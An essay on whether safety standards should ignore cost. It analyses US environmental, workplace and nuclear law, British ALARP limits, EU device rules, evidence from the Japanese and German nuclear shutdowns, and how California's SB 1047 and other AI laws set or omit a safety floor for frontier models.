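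In 1976 the EPA required factories to cut their emissions to the lowest level that the best available equipment could achieve, a reduction of about 95 per cent. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, later argued that the EPA had to ban the emissions altogether because no level was known to be harmless. According to the EPA, applying that principle to every such pollutant would have ended steelmaking, oil refining and the use of coal or nuclear energy to generate electricity.

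Bork (1987), writing for the full D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the EPA did not have to ban every emission, because "safe" does not mean free of risk. But the EPA also could not treat emissions as safe just because they were controlled with the best available equipment. At the hearing, the EPA's lawyer had said that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could set the limit at 99 if going lower would cost too much.

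Bork required the EPA to first decide what level of risk is acceptable, looking only at health. If no level is acceptable, the limit must be zero. The EPA may then set a stricter limit to allow for scientific uncertainty, and it may consider cost and technology in deciding how much stricter. For example, if it finds that 10 parts per million is safe, and that factories can reach 4 at reasonable expense but not 2, it may choose 4. If the factories could reach only 15, the EPA would still have to require 10, and some might have to close.

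The D.C. Circuit found nearly the same structure in the Atomic Energy Act that year. Williams, who objected to the ban on considering cost when setting the nuclear floor, sat on the court that decided the vinyl chloride case without dissent. Unlike the Clean Air Act, which required the additional margin, the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC choose whether to go beyond adequate protection.

The ruling did not necessarily require a lower limit for vinyl chloride. The EPA had estimated that uncontrolled factories caused at most 20 cancers a year among 4.6 million neighbours, so a 95 per cent cut would leave about one at most. The EPA might have been able to defend that as acceptable, but it had not tried. The ruling forced the agency to say how much risk it would accept. When it next regulated benzene, another carcinogen, it proposed four different figures (Travis, 1988). In 1989 it chose a presumptive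 limit of about a 1 in 10,000 lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed person. In 1990 Congress rewrote the section to require technology-based standards first and then a review of the remaining risk.

### What an industry can achieve

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on toxic substances at work. Its statute requires it to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers serious damage to health. The Supreme Court settled most of what this means in two cases.

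One case concerned benzene, which can cause leukaemia. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, which it considered the lowest feasible level. The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980, in a decision that FindLaw reproduces. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices supporting the result), held that OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant risk". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant.

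Stevens did not decide whether OSHA had to compare costs with benefits, but he described the new limit as expensive. It would have cost refineries about $82,000 for each of the 300 refinery workers it protected. Industry witnesses had testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that rate comes to a 1 in 2,000 risk of death for each worker, which is not far from Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on.

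The question of cost came up again a year later in a case about cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "feasible" means "capable of being done". OSHA therefore did not have to show that the benefits of its dust limit justified the cost of about $656 million, because Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. If a cost-benefit analysis favoured a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre but the industry could achieve 500, OSHA had to choose 500. Bork, then in private practice, had argued the case for the industry.

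Cost still matters to this minimum, because a limit that an industry cannot afford isn't feasible. The test applies to the industry as a whole. The Court upheld the limit even though OSHA had predicted that "some marginal employers may shut down". The justices left open whether OSHA could impose a standard that threatened an entire industry's long-term profits. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1980) of a 1980 decision on lead, a standard may not bankrupt a substantial number of firms in an industry.

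Congress had a reason to ignore the finances of individual firms. A 1970 Senate report observed that careless employers undercut careful ones, and that many small firms could not afford to invest in safety and stay competitive unless the law made everyone do so. A common minimum therefore removes part of the hardship companies complain about. Congress also offered loans to small businesses and ruled out economic hardship as a ground for a temporary variance.

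Under the lead standard, as the D.C. Circuit (1991) described it, an employer that could not meet the exposure limit could avoid a penalty by proving that it had reduced exposure as far as feasible through engineering and changes in working methods. Its workers could then use respirators to make up the difference.

*OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, examines how OSHA applies the test. The agency presumes that an industry can afford a limit that costs less than 1 per cent of its revenue and less than 10 per cent of its profits. For an industry with annual revenue of $1 billion and profits of $80 million, a limit costing $7 million a year passes. One costing $9 million would take more than 11 per cent of profits, so OSHA would look more closely at whether the industry could afford it.

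In the four standards the note studied, technology rather than cost determined how low OSHA set the limits, and the remaining risks were large. For hexavalent chromium, a metal compound used in plating and pigments, OSHA estimated that its new limit would still leave between 10 and 45 additional lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years. It had proposed a limit five times stricter but decided that too many industries could not meet it without respirators, which it does not count when judging what is feasible. A law can therefore forbid cost-benefit analysis and still allow risks that the EPA or the NRC would find hard to call safe.

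A feasibility test also makes the regulator depend on companies for information. In the cotton case, the cost estimate OSHA adopted came from an industry witness who said his sources were confidential and that "You can only take my word for the figures." The Supreme Court excused the resulting imprecision, but according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), another court found in 1992 that OSHA had failed to show that 428 new exposure limits were feasible.

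### The British limits

British law requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same duty as ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer must therefore take a precaution even when the burden somewhat outweighs the benefit.

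A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant led the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish numerical limits in 1988. It extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The figures are a person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Region | Workers | Public | Treatment of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Cannot justify the risk, save in exceptional circumstances |
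| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Counts only if grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Regulators rarely ask for more, although the duty remains |

The HSE also proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based its limit for workers on the risks of the most dangerous jobs society already accepted, such as deep-sea fishing. NRC staff had used a similar comparison in 1973.

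For the middle region, suppose 100 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 chance of death per year, and a new guard on a machine would halve it. Over 20 years the guard would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £400,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a guard costing £800,000. British law would probably still require the guard, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. No statute sets the multiple, but regulators have used factors of roughly 2 to 10, with higher factors for higher risks.

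The relevant cost is that of the precaution, and HSE guidance excludes the employer's ability to pay. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An inspector can also order dangerous work to stop.

The upper limits are guidance rather than legislation, and most industries are already well below them, so ALARP usually determines how far employers must reduce risk. Some European officials thought that even ALARP gave too much weight to cost. The European Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that EU law made employers responsible for safety without generally limiting that responsibility to what was reasonably practicable. The Commission lost in 2007 because the court found that it had not proved its case.

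### Medical devices and "as far as possible"

The EU's rules on medical devices have led to a similar dispute. Its 1993 directive required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Manufacturers usually complied with the directive by following ISO 14971, an international risk management standard. The standard described ALARP as one acceptable approach and allowed manufacturers to consider economic practicability.

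The 2012 European edition of the standard added annexes that pointed out the conflict. According to the annexes, the directive did not allow manufacturers to weigh economic considerations, even through ALARP, and required them to reduce even negligible risks. Read literally, this is stricter than US nuclear law, because it seems to ban considering cost for any improvement, with no second tier where cost may be considered.

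Manufacturers objected that such a duty has no end. An engineer can nearly always add another sensor to an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, and then another to check the first. Each sensor would make the pump slightly safer and more expensive, until some hospitals could no longer afford it.

The regulation that replaced the directive in 2017 partly answers this objection. It defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer may therefore leave out an extra alarm if the alarm would distract nurses and cause mistakes. The definition does not mention cost. A manufacturer could argue that a device does no good for patients who cannot afford it, but the regulation defines the ratio in terms of the benefits and risks of using the device, which makes it hard to count patients who never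 receive it.

Cost may still matter indirectly. The regulation requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which in practice means accepted good practice rather than the most advanced technology. A precaution that nobody uses because it is too expensive is unlikely to become good practice. The risk management duties in the EU's AI Act could raise the same problem.

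A manufacturer that fails to meet the requirements cannot lawfully put the device on the market, and authorities can order it to withdraw a dangerous one. National authorities may allow an exception in the interest of patients' health, but not to rescue the manufacturer. In 2023, when hospitals risked losing devices that were still waiting for certificates, the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 for many older products. As with air pollution, the deadlines changed but the safety requirements stayed the same. The extension excluded devices that posed an unacceptable risk.

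### Numbers and excuses

A floor can be a published number, like the HSE's limits, or a judgment that the regulator makes case by case. Air quality standards are also numbers, but the EPA sets them by judgment, and in *Whitman* the Supreme Court did not require Congress to say how much pollution is too much. "Adequate protection" and "as far as possible" leave even more to judgment.

A numerical limit set without regard to cost need not be strict. The British limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would amount to about 1 in 140 over a 70-year life. The EPA's presumptive limit for benzene was 1 in 10,000 over a whole lifetime, about 70 times stricter. The two limits serve different purposes, however, because in Britain ALARP is expected to reduce the risk well below the limit.

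The laws also differ on whether infeasibility is an excuse. It does not excuse a reactor that lacks adequate protection, and under the 1987 ruling it did not excuse a factory with unsafe emissions. British law accepts it only for risks below the intolerable region. In US workplace law, feasibility helps define the minimum, so the standard can be only as protective as the industry's technology and finances allow.

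OSHA's highest estimate of the risk at its chromium limit is 45 deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years, an average of 1 in 1,000 a year. The HSE's intolerable region begins at exactly that level. British guidance would treat any higher risk as a reason to stop the work, whereas OSHA could permit it if the industry had no feasible way to reduce it.

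## Can a floor that ignores cost do more harm than good?

A floor that ignores cost does more harm than good if the expense of meeting it causes more deaths than the floor prevents. A reactor that closes because its owner cannot afford a safety measure no longer endangers people nearby, but the coal plants that replace it may kill more people through air pollution. Economists have estimated that the reactor shutdowns in Japan and Germany after the Fukushima accident caused large numbers of deaths. But those countries shut down whole groups of reactors, while a floor shuts down only the reactors that fail to meet it. The studies therefore show how much harm a floor could do if it closed many plants, but give little reason to think that floors usually close that many.

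### Two tests at one plant

A safety floor might require that no neighbour of a plant face more than a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by it. A plant that exposes each of its 20,000 neighbours to a 5 in a million chance would cause an expected 0.1 deaths per year. Repairing it to meet the floor would cut this to 0.02, preventing 1.6 expected deaths over 20 years. At $9 million per death prevented, the value behind the NRC's current figures, the benefit is worth $14.4 million.

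The table applies both tests to this repair and to some variations, leaving out discounting and property damage.

| Yearly risk to each neighbour | Neighbours | Benefit | Cost | Floor | Cost-benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 5 to 1 in a million | 20,000 | $14.4 million | $5 million | Requires it | Passes |
| Falls from 5 to 1 in a million | 20,000 | $14.4 million | $40 million | Requires it | Fails |
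| Falls from 5 to 1 in a million | 200,000 | $144 million | $40 million | Requires it | Passes |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 in a million | 20,000 | $1.8 million | $1 million | Does not require it | Passes |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 in a million | 20,000 | $1.8 million | $10 million | Does not require it | Fails |

The tests give different results in the second and fourth rows. The fourth causes no difficulty under a two-tier law, because the regulator can order the measure as an enhancement. The dispute is about the second row, where the plant falls short of the floor and the repair costs more than its benefit. There, the floor requires the owner to spend $25 million for each death prevented.

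The plants in the second and third rows are equally dangerous to each person who lives nearby, and the repair costs the same at both. The cost-benefit test protects only the larger community, because the same money protects ten times as many people there. A floor gives both communities the same protection.

### Small savings for many people

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the law professor Keating (2018) defends rules that ignore cost on moral grounds. Keating objects that cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were one person. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay bears the risk and receives the money, but when a plant skips a repair, its neighbours bear the risk while its owners and customers keep the money. If the gains are larger than the losses, the total looks like an improvement even though the neighbours are worse off.

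Keating borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Most of us think the station should free him however large the audience is, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. Keating compares the consumers and shareholders who pay for safety to the viewers. If a million customers shared the cost of the $40 million repair over 20 years, each would pay $2 a year.

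Keating also argues that physical harm matters more than most benefits, because death or severe disability takes away the ability to pursue almost any aim, and few benefits add as much to a person's life. He would still leave alone risks too small to be "significant", since eliminating all risk would mean stopping all activity, and he does not conclude that life has infinite value. His example of a threshold is a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. For comparison, he notes that Americans already face about a 1 in 9,160 chance of dying in a car accident each year.

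This case is stronger because the dead cannot be compensated. In *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, Keating notes that negligence law relies on money damages to make people careful. Damages can compensate a farmer whose crop a factory has ruined, but not someone the factory has killed. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he infers that where an injury is irreparable, the law must treat people fairly before anyone imposes the risk.

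This is a good reason to prevent accidents instead of waiting to pay for them, but a regulator who uses cost-benefit analysis also acts before the accident. The case for ignoring cost depends much more on Keating's refusal to add up small savings. That refusal is persuasive if the repair costs everyone $2 a year, but less so if the cost falls heavily on a few people, such as workers who lose their jobs or pensioners who can no longer afford to heat their homes.

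### Bankruptcy and industry figures

Bankruptcy and legal limits on liability, which Judge Williams mentioned in the 1987 case, can greatly weaken an owner's reasons to buy safety devices. A company worth $2 billion might own a plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that would do $200 billion of damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its share is $20,000. A device that halves the risk for $100,000 a year would save society $1 million a year but the company only $10,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

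The damage figure is plausible. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, cite an estimate that the Fukushima accident will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years, and they expect Japanese society to bear most of it. The same problem arises for any company whose worst accident could cost more than the company is worth.

But this argument supports compulsory safety rules in general, not rules that ignore cost. A regulator who counted the full $200 billion would order the device because it passes a cost-benefit test, and Williams was defending cost-justified enhancements. The argument does rule out exemptions for financial hardship, because a company close to bankruptcy has the least to lose from an accident and so should be the last to receive one.

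Another argument for ignoring cost is that companies can mislead regulators about it. Regulators often depend on companies for cost estimates, as OSHA did when it relied on an industry witness's confidential sources in the cotton dust case. Companies have a reason to exaggerate if a high estimate can defeat a requirement, but not if the regulator is barred from considering cost. However, companies also supply much of the evidence about risk and can argue that a plant is safer than it is. A floor that ignores cost gives them more reason to do this, because they can no longer defeat a requirement by inflating its cost.

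Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, go further and reject cost-benefit analysis as a method for setting environmental standards, calling it biased and misleading. They object to putting prices on life and health, and to discounting future harm. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a death valued at $9 million today has a present value of only about $300,000 if it occurs in 50 years. A floor that limits the risk in every year avoids the discounting problem, because it protects people in 50 years as strictly as it protects people today. But somebody must still judge that a risk of 1 in a million is acceptable and 5 in a million is not.

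### Lives on both sides

Williams's main argument against ignoring cost is that when energy is scarce, insisting on a very expensive precaution can cause more deaths than it prevents. This argument doesn't require putting a price on life. In his opinion in the D.C. Circuit case, he wrote that the Atomic Energy Act would in that situation become a virtual "suicide pact", a phrase he borrowed from a 1949 Supreme Court dissent.

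Keating's own principles support Williams here. His 2003 article discusses a vaccine that prevents many cases of polio but causes a smaller number. Withdrawing it to protect the people it would harm would leave more people dead or crippled, so Keating concludes that using it is fair. In the 2018 article, he accepts that a poorer society might need to tolerate more pesticide on its crops if it could not otherwise feed everyone. His case for ignoring cost therefore assumes a society rich enough that paying for safety only reduces its wealth. If people would die because of a safety measure, he would compare the harms.

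The vaccine is an easier case than the reactor, because everyone who takes it was already at risk of polio and has the same chance of benefiting. The people who live near a reactor are mostly not the people who breathe the smoke from a distant coal plant. Keating deferred harder cases in which every option carries risk. It seems reasonable to give the neighbours' claim some weight beyond their numbers, so that a regulator need not keep an unsafe reactor running to save eleven strangers if ten neighbours would die as a result. But it is hard to see how fairness to the ten could justify closing the reactor if that would kill a thousand strangers.

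A floor that ignores cost does more harm than good only if the required measure is so expensive that the plant closes, no cheaper measure can meet the standard, the plant's replacement is more dangerous, and nobody else will pay. If a country needs the plant to keep people alive, the government can pay for the repair when the company can't. Public money would not help if engineers did not know how to make the plant safe, or if the repair took years and people needed the electricity in the meantime.

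### What the money could do elsewhere

A more common objection is that money spent on a small risk cannot be spent on a larger one. The $40 million repair prevents 1.6 deaths. If a road safety programme could prevent one death for every $2 million, the same sum would prevent 20. Guido Calabresi, a scholar of accident law, raised a similar worry about spending millions to rescue a few identified people when general safety measures would save many more. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues that regulators must assess both costs and benefits to make decisions based on evidence.

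Keating replies that this reasoning leads to odd conclusions. He cites a statistician who calculated that being unmarried shortens a man's life by 3,500 days on average and smoking by 2,250. The statistician suggested that a rational government would set up computer dating services instead of legislating about nuclear power or diet drinks. Keating also uses the philosopher Annette Baier's point that there is almost always a more efficient use for money than saving the life now in danger, so someone who always waited for the better use would let a great many people die.

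The dating example shows that governments may care about more than the number of days people live, but it does not show that the road programme would save fewer lives than the repair. Baier's point is a good objection to endless postponement but a poor one to paying for the road programme first and the repair second.

A better reply is that the money would probably not go to road safety. If the regulator excuses the owner from the repair, the owner keeps the $40 million and may pay it to shareholders or use it to cut prices. Calabresi's objection is strongest when the same people control both uses of the money, as when a health service chooses between treatments. It also applies inside a nuclear plant, where engineers who spend a year on a trivial risk have less time for serious ones.

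Even if nobody redirects the money, higher costs can damage health by making people poorer, as Justice Scalia accepted in *Whitman*. The Japanese shutdowns provide some evidence about the size of this effect.

### Japan's idle reactors

By May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had stopped. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead, and the government let them raise electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, asked whether people died because they could no longer afford as much heating.

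Before the accident, Hokkaido, in the cold north, got 44 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Chugoku got only 3 per cent. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 33 per cent in Hokkaido and 15 per cent in Chugoku. Neidell and colleagues used such regional differences to estimate the effect of prices, with monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. They adjusted for weather, seasonal patterns, national trends and lasting changes in each city's habits after the earthquake.

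A 10 per cent price rise reduced electricity use by about 3 per cent, after a delay of around two months while bills arrived. The economists also found that hours below freezing killed more people when electricity was more expensive, but they found no such effect in hot weather. The result held when they excluded the northern regions, where more households heat with kerosene or gas.

They estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities over four years. These cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so they put the national total at more than 4,500, assuming that people elsewhere faced similar temperatures and responded in the same way. They cite a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Together these come to 1,362, slightly more than the estimate for the cities alone, so their conclusion that the higher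 prices killed more people than the accident depends on extending the result to the rest of the country.

We also can't tell from that comparison whether stopping the reactors was a mistake. Because the accident had already happened, the benefit of the shutdown was a lower chance of another one, which the study does not estimate. The 4,500 deaths do not include any from the additional air pollution, which would count against the shutdown.

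Japan's experience only partly shows the effect of a safety floor. From July 2013, reactors had to meet stricter standards before restarting, which resembles enforcing a floor, and the first restarted in August 2015. But the study measures the effect of losing all the country's reactors in a short time, whatever their condition. A single safety measure affects prices far less. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, so a $40 million repair spread over 20 years would add about 25 cents per megawatt-hour, a small fraction of 1 per cent of what households typically pay.

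### Germany's phase-out

Germany had seventeen reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident. It closed eight of them within months, another in 2015 and a tenth in 2017. Jarvis and colleagues collected hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants from 2010 to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would produce with and without the closures, to separate the effect of the phase-out from that of the rapid growth of wind and solar power.

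Jarvis and colleagues found that the phase-out reduced nuclear production by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of the lost production, and the rest came mainly from gas, lignite (a soft and dirty form of coal) and imports. They multiplied each plant's extra production by its recorded emissions and used published estimates of the harm done by such emissions to estimate more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued these deaths at $8.7 billion and put the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, including higher production costs and damage to the climate.

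As a check, they estimated pollution from monitors near the plants instead, counting only people within 20 kilometres. This gave $4.3 billion of harm from early deaths, about half as much. In the published version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the total cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out was worthwhile.

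The 2020 figures imply about 21 deaths for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, or roughly 165 a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The lower estimate implies about 80 a year. In the example at the start of this section, the plant that failed the floor caused an expected 0.1 deaths a year. Closing it and burning German coal instead would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

The owner would probably pay for the repair, though. In the German data, electricity sold for about $46 per megawatt-hour without the phase-out, while a reactor cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would therefore earn around $290 million a year before fixed costs such as staff and maintenance, enough to pay for a $40 million repair in less than two months. The owner might not pay for a $4 billion repair, or for a $40 million repair at an old plant that barely covered its fixed costs.

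German politicians did not give the owners that choice. They took eight older reactors offline for testing, but after mass protests they decided to close every reactor by 2022, whether or not it could meet a safety standard. The study is strong evidence against closing working reactors while coal plants are ready to replace them, but it provides little evidence about a rule that lets a reactor run once its owner has fixed a specific danger.

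The harm also depends on what replaces the reactors, so a floor that would have been deadly on a grid full of coal plants may do little harm on a cleaner one. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled the closure of every US nuclear plant and found that pollution would kill an additional 5,200 people in one year if coal, gas and oil made up the shortfall, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*. With the larger supply of renewable energy expected by 2030, the figure fell to 260, according to Power Technology's *research suggests replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels could increase air pollution*.

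### Safety rules and the price of new plants

A floor can also do harm by preventing companies from building reactors. This harm is harder to see, because nobody can point to the reactor that would have replaced a coal plant. Its size depends partly on how much of a reactor's price is due to safety rules.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of US construction costs. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase. They also found that workers at recent projects were far less productive than the industry had expected.

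Regulation may still have contributed to the soft costs. If the NRC changes a requirement halfway through construction, workers may have to wait for new drawings or redo a wall, and the extra hours will be counted as labour. The study also doesn't separate adequate protection from enhancements. A containment building is part of the minimum, but some of the detailed rules on how to build and document it may not be. The floor's share of construction costs is therefore uncertain, but it must be smaller than the share from safety rules as a whole.

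Each year of delay to a new 1,000-megawatt reactor would also cause between 80 and 165 deaths, if the reactor would displace the same mix of power that replaced Germany's reactors. The delays that Congress's auditors described in 1985 happened because NRC staff asked for changes without analysing whether they were worthwhile. A better procedure could have prevented those delays without letting cost lower the safety floor.

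### Limiting the harm

Regulators could reduce the risk of a harmful floor by making it less demanding. If the floor in the example allowed a risk of 10 in a million, the plant would already meet it. The $40 million repair would then be a possible enhancement, and it would not be made because it would fail the cost test. But the 20,000 neighbours would continue to face five times the risk that the stricter floor allowed.

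It also matters who lowers the standard and why. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the NRC may not use the expense of meeting a 1-in-a-million standard as a reason to choose 10 in a million, but Congress could. The NRC could still arrive at an affordable standard by comparing the risk with everyday dangers, as staff at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did in 1973. A modest floor makes most sense when the second tier works, because the floor can then address dangers that almost nobody would defend and leave the rest to the cost test.

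Another possibility is to let the regulator consider deaths but not financial cost. It could then refuse to order a measure that would kill more people than it saved. This fits Keating's reasoning about the vaccine and would answer Williams without putting a price on life.

But economists can estimate deaths from regulatory costs. Suppose a company produces a study estimating that every $20 million of these costs causes one death, because poorer people live shorter lives. The $40 million repair would then cause two deaths and prevent 1.6, so the regulator would have to drop it. The rule would have become a cost-benefit test that values a life at $20 million instead of $9 million. To prevent this, the regulator could count only deaths with a specific physical cause, such as radiation received by the repair crew or smoke from the plants that would replace the reactor. That would exclude the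 deaths from cold in Japan, which are real but result from higher electricity bills.

Even the harm from smoke is hard to predict, as the difference between 5,200 and 260 deaths in the American model shows. A company that wanted to avoid a repair would assume that coal would replace its reactor. The regulator would need to make the company prove this and ask whether a temporary measure could make the reactor safe enough to run.

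Williams acknowledged that Congress could amend the Act if it ever became a suicide pact. Legislatures sometimes give such relief. In 1981, for example, Congress gave steelmakers more time to meet air standards. One advantage of an amendment is that elected politicians must accept the greater risk openly, whereas a regulator could accept it quietly by calling a plant adequately protected.

But legislators may not notice the emergency, or may not want to act. More than 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey cited by Jarvis and colleagues. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people fear a nuclear accident more than they notice deaths from air pollution, and a politician who reopened a reactor that had failed a safety standard would get little credit for deaths that did not happen. A waiver written into the law beforehand could work faster. The 1970 Clean Air Act had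 one for plants whose continued operation was essential to public health, but an official who can grant waivers has to decide which of the many companies claiming to be essential really are.

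## Do present AI laws and company policies contain such a floor?

No AI law in force in December 2026 sets a level of safety that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, must reach whatever it costs. The European Union comes closest. It requires developers to reduce serious risks and can order a model off the market, but it lets each company draft its own criteria for acceptable risk. California makes large developers follow safety plans that they write themselves, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Both states' legislatures had earlier passed bills banning the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk", but California's governor vetoed one and New York rewrote the other. The companies' own policies go further in places, but the companies can change them, and some policies allow weaker safeguards when competitors are less careful.

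| Text | Status | Minimum level of safety | May cost lower it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bill, 2024 | Vetoed | No release at "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Probably | A court |
| California law, 2025 | In force | None beyond the developer's own plan | Yes, if the developer changes its plan | The developer |
| New York law, first version | Replaced in 2026 | No release at "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Probably | A court |
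| New York law, amended version | Starts 1 January 2027 | None beyond the developer's own plan | Yes, if the developer changes its plan | The developer |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Enacted in 2024 | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" | The text does not mention cost | The provider, then the authorities |
| EU rules for the most capable models | In force | Developers must mitigate "systemic risks" | The text does not mention cost | The developer, then the European Commission |
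| US superintelligence bill, 2026 | Proposed | A ban | No | Congress |

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

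In June 2024 the draft of California's SB 1047 required each developer to have a written safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators. The NRC uses nearly the same phrase, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout.

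A developer can take reasonable care without gaining reasonable assurance, which concerns the result rather than the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer has run every test that a sensible company would pay for and still cannot tell whether its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. It may have taken reasonable care, but it has no reasonable assurance that the model is safe enough, so the June draft would have required it to keep testing or stop.

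Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that the standard changed from reasonable assurance to reasonable care because models can behave in unexpected ways, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in negligence law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that the earlier draft never required developers to prove that every possible use of a model was safe, although opponents had complained that it did. The draft stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings expected the new wording to make the safety requirement less rigorous but more legally certain, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

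### How reasonable care lets cost in

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). He had to decide when the owner of a barge must keep an attendant on board in case it breaks loose. Hand wrote that the answer depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if:

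B < P × L

When a precaution would reduce the probability of an accident without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction. For example, a model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage, and a filter on dangerous requests might halve that chance. The filter is worth 1/2,000 × $50 billion, or $25 million, so if it costs $10 million, reasonable care requires it. Delaying the release by six months so that engineers could remove the remaining risk would be worth another $25 million. If the delay would cost $200 million, the formula does not require it, and the company may release the model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster.

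Under a cost-blind floor, the regulator would first ask whether a 1 in 2,000 chance of such a disaster was acceptable. If it was not, the company would have to wait, regardless of the $200 million.

The formula can still require expensive precautions when the possible loss is large. If the attack could do $1 trillion of damage, removing the remaining risk would be worth $500 million, and the company would have to accept the delay. But nobody has good statistics on how often an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so a company that wants to avoid an expensive precaution can argue for a lower probability. The NRC's cost test for backfits has the same weakness, although nuclear engineers have decades of operating records to work from.

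Courts seldom put numbers into Hand's formula. Judges normally tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and juries may give human life more weight than the formula suggests. Negligence law also generally ignores the defendant's wealth. A developer could argue that a precaution was too expensive for the safety it would bring, but not that the company was short of money.

SB 1047 could also have let commercial pressure weaken the standard of care. Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care were to consider whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with comparably powerful models. If every company saved money by skipping the same test, each could cite the others as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The bill limited this defence by making the comparison "relevant but not conclusive". Hand similarly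 held, in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

### A ban on unreasonable risk

SB 1047 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything but training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban would have applied even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution.

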